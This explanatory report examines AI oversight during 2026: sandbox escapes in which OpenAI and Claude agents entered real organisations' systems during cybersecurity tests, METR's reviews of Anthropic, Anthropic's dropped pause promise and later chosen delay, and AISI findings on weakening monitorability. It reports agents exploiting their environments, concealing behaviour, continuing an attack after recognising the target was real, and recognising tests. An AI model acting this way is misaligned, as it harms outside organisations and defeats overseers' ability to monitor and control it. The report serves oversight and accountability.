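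Under the Code, signs of a healthy risk culture include reminding staff each year of the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. The experts who led the drafting considered existing legal protection inadequate and asked the AI Office to open its own reporting channel, which it did in November 2025. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and sends complaints about the scaling officer to at least one board member. It also promises to share the complete risk report with at least 200 employees. Some of them will know the tests first-hand and could notice if the report left out a result or an objection that the directors should have seen.

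## How frontier developers' layers performed in 2026

Most of the roles in the Code of Practice matter when a company decides whether to release a model. The best-known failures of 2026 happened earlier, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing what their models could do.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah 2026: *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests.

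### Who noticed the agents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous system was responsible but did not at first know whose, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*. OpenAI identified the system as its own five days later. SmarterX's *OpenAI's Agent Escaped Its Testing Ground and Hacked Hugging Face*, a company blog post, says OpenAI took about a week to realise its own agent was responsible. That fits the other dates if the intrusion began shortly before Hugging Face detected it.

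OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken. Some received a reward for it, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have seen agents getting better at their tasks. OpenAI's August report added that agents had broken into the company's own systems during internal tests, and that some had tried to conceal their behaviour (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026)). ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) records that OpenAI had by then found that the escape affected more outside organisations than it first reported.

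So OpenAI had some of the necessary information but either misinterpreted it or failed to act on it adequately, as with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. OpenAI has since reportedly begun to replace its safety framework, and in November it let outside assessors work inside the company.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the three incidents until OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. Staff began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day and had found the incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, about three months before. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected the intrusion. The fastest response came from a public software registry, whose automatic security system removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude published it, but 15 real systems had already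 run the package.

### One false belief

In each test, Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the environment. Anthropic and Irregular thought it had no internet connection, and Claude was told this in its instructions, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

That mistake weakened several safeguards at once. A sealed environment seems to need little watching, and Anthropic ran these tests without the monitoring and filters it applies to released models. The models still had their safety training, but for most of each run Claude treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. Another reviewer who had read the same test description would not have helped.

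Reading more transcripts would have helped only a little. The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so someone who read a random thousand would have had a 4% chance of opening one of the six. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 13 years of full-time work. But one attempt to reach the internet from inside each environment before the tests began could have exposed the open connection in a few minutes. Anthropic includes such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with live monitoring and a closer look at transcripts and network logs.

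The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that Anthropic's first review missed some test sessions, in which the company later found a fourth case, from January. According to SecurityWeek, the model had tried to abandon that task, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it. If the setup had let the model stop and alert a person, someone might have examined the environment in January.

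Anthropic describes the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup rather than in what the models were trying to do. The open connection supports this view, but the transcripts complicate it. In the four runs that did the most damage, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, where its plan would be an actual attack, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Only the newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

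Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best. But three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence of a trend, and a company would naturally prefer to blame a misconfigured machine rather than its model.

Anthropic said it would expand continuous monitoring of its tests and check its vendors more rigorously. It was also arranging for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, to conduct an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

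Outside testers can make the same kind of mistake. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing its test design.

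One part of the system worked well, in that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI published. By contrast, the warning from Davis-Besse had still not reached the control room at Three Mile Island after 18 months.

### The European Commission's response

The Commission could not have enforced the AI Act's rules for these models in July because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. In October its AI Office sent both companies requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. They became public twelve weeks after OpenAI's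 disclosure.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal EU investigations could open that month or slip to January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission says publicly only that it is assessing the replies. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

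*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the models were still in testing. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission's powers over the tests in which the damage occurred will be much weaker than its strong powers over models on the market.

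### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had shown in the spring that an outside reviewer can add evidence missing from a developer's own report. Anthropic's February risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. Part of the case rested on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. A careful reader could have found the miscounted answer in the survey data, but judging whether the conclusion was right took evidence from outside the report.

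METR's access varied considerably over the year. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither. Even an unused veto weakens this kind of check, because the public cannot tell how many unfavourable reviews a company has suppressed.

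The November assessment was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

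METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
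| The same measurement with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

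Inside access seems to have changed the reviewers' minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. He adds that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from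 one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published wording was defensible, but a director who read only the public version would have thought a doubling was further away than Anthropic's staff did.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that they appeared to have crossed it already.

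Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review influenced the decision, though Anthropic might have reached it anyway.

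METR had no power to stop or slow anything at Anthropic. Its influence came from publishing, and Anthropic controlled part of what it could publish. The company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could spread the danger METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell how much this influenced the decision.

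METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore tell that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Congress would then not need the company's permission to see it, but would need people able to understand it.

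### From a promised pause to a chosen delay

No outside reviewer could make Anthropic stop, so much depended on its own rules. The company had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026 because it thought pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace of AI development.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also cite the dropped promise. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to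 develop faster, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of agreement on what Anthropic should do.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wanted to use the time to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue.

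The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, or roughly one day later for every two or three weeks of waiting. A likely reason is that the smaller-scale research continues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and can make up much of the lost time.

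An estimate like this depends on uncertain assumptions about how research turns into new capabilities. It also measures only how long the danger is postponed. Six weeks could be worth much more than two or three days if Anthropic used them to fix weaknesses like the open connection in its test environments. Outsiders could judge this if the company said what it meant to fix and let someone check in January whether it had.

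The delay partly answers critics of the February decision, because it shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down even when no rule requires it. But Amodei could choose when to delay and for how long, and he could decide differently if a competitor were about to overtake Anthropic. The old promise was meant to bind the company in that situation. Its weakness was that Anthropic would have had to judge for itself whether its safeguards were adequate.

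As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait addresses a gap that the July incidents exposed, since a model can do harm inside a company long before anyone decides whether to release it. It will act as a layer of oversight only if someone spends the two weeks testing the model and has the authority to extend the wait.

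### Interpreting models that write less down

Much of what Anthropic learned about its incidents came from text the models had written. It knew that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real target because the model had written this in its reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reasons to expect such text to be less useful in future.

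AISI found that newer models can solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only manage problems that would take up to about six minutes. An overseer can therefore no longer assume that a difficult plan would leave a written trace, though the finding does not show that models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

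Another difficulty is that models can recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests can be misleading. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

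AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that overseers need to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies nobody sanctioned. Suppose an agent connects to a company that is not in the test plan, and its written reasoning never mentions the connection. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning will pass the run, but one who can read network records will check who owns the address and learn within minutes that the company is real.

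Reviewers therefore need some of the skills of a security investigator, such as reconstructing events from records that the model did not write. They also need to design tests that are hard to distinguish from ordinary work and compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. More senior people need less technical knowledge, but they should know what kind of evidence they are relying on. A director reading a case for release could ask how much of it would still hold without anything the model wrote about its own intentions.
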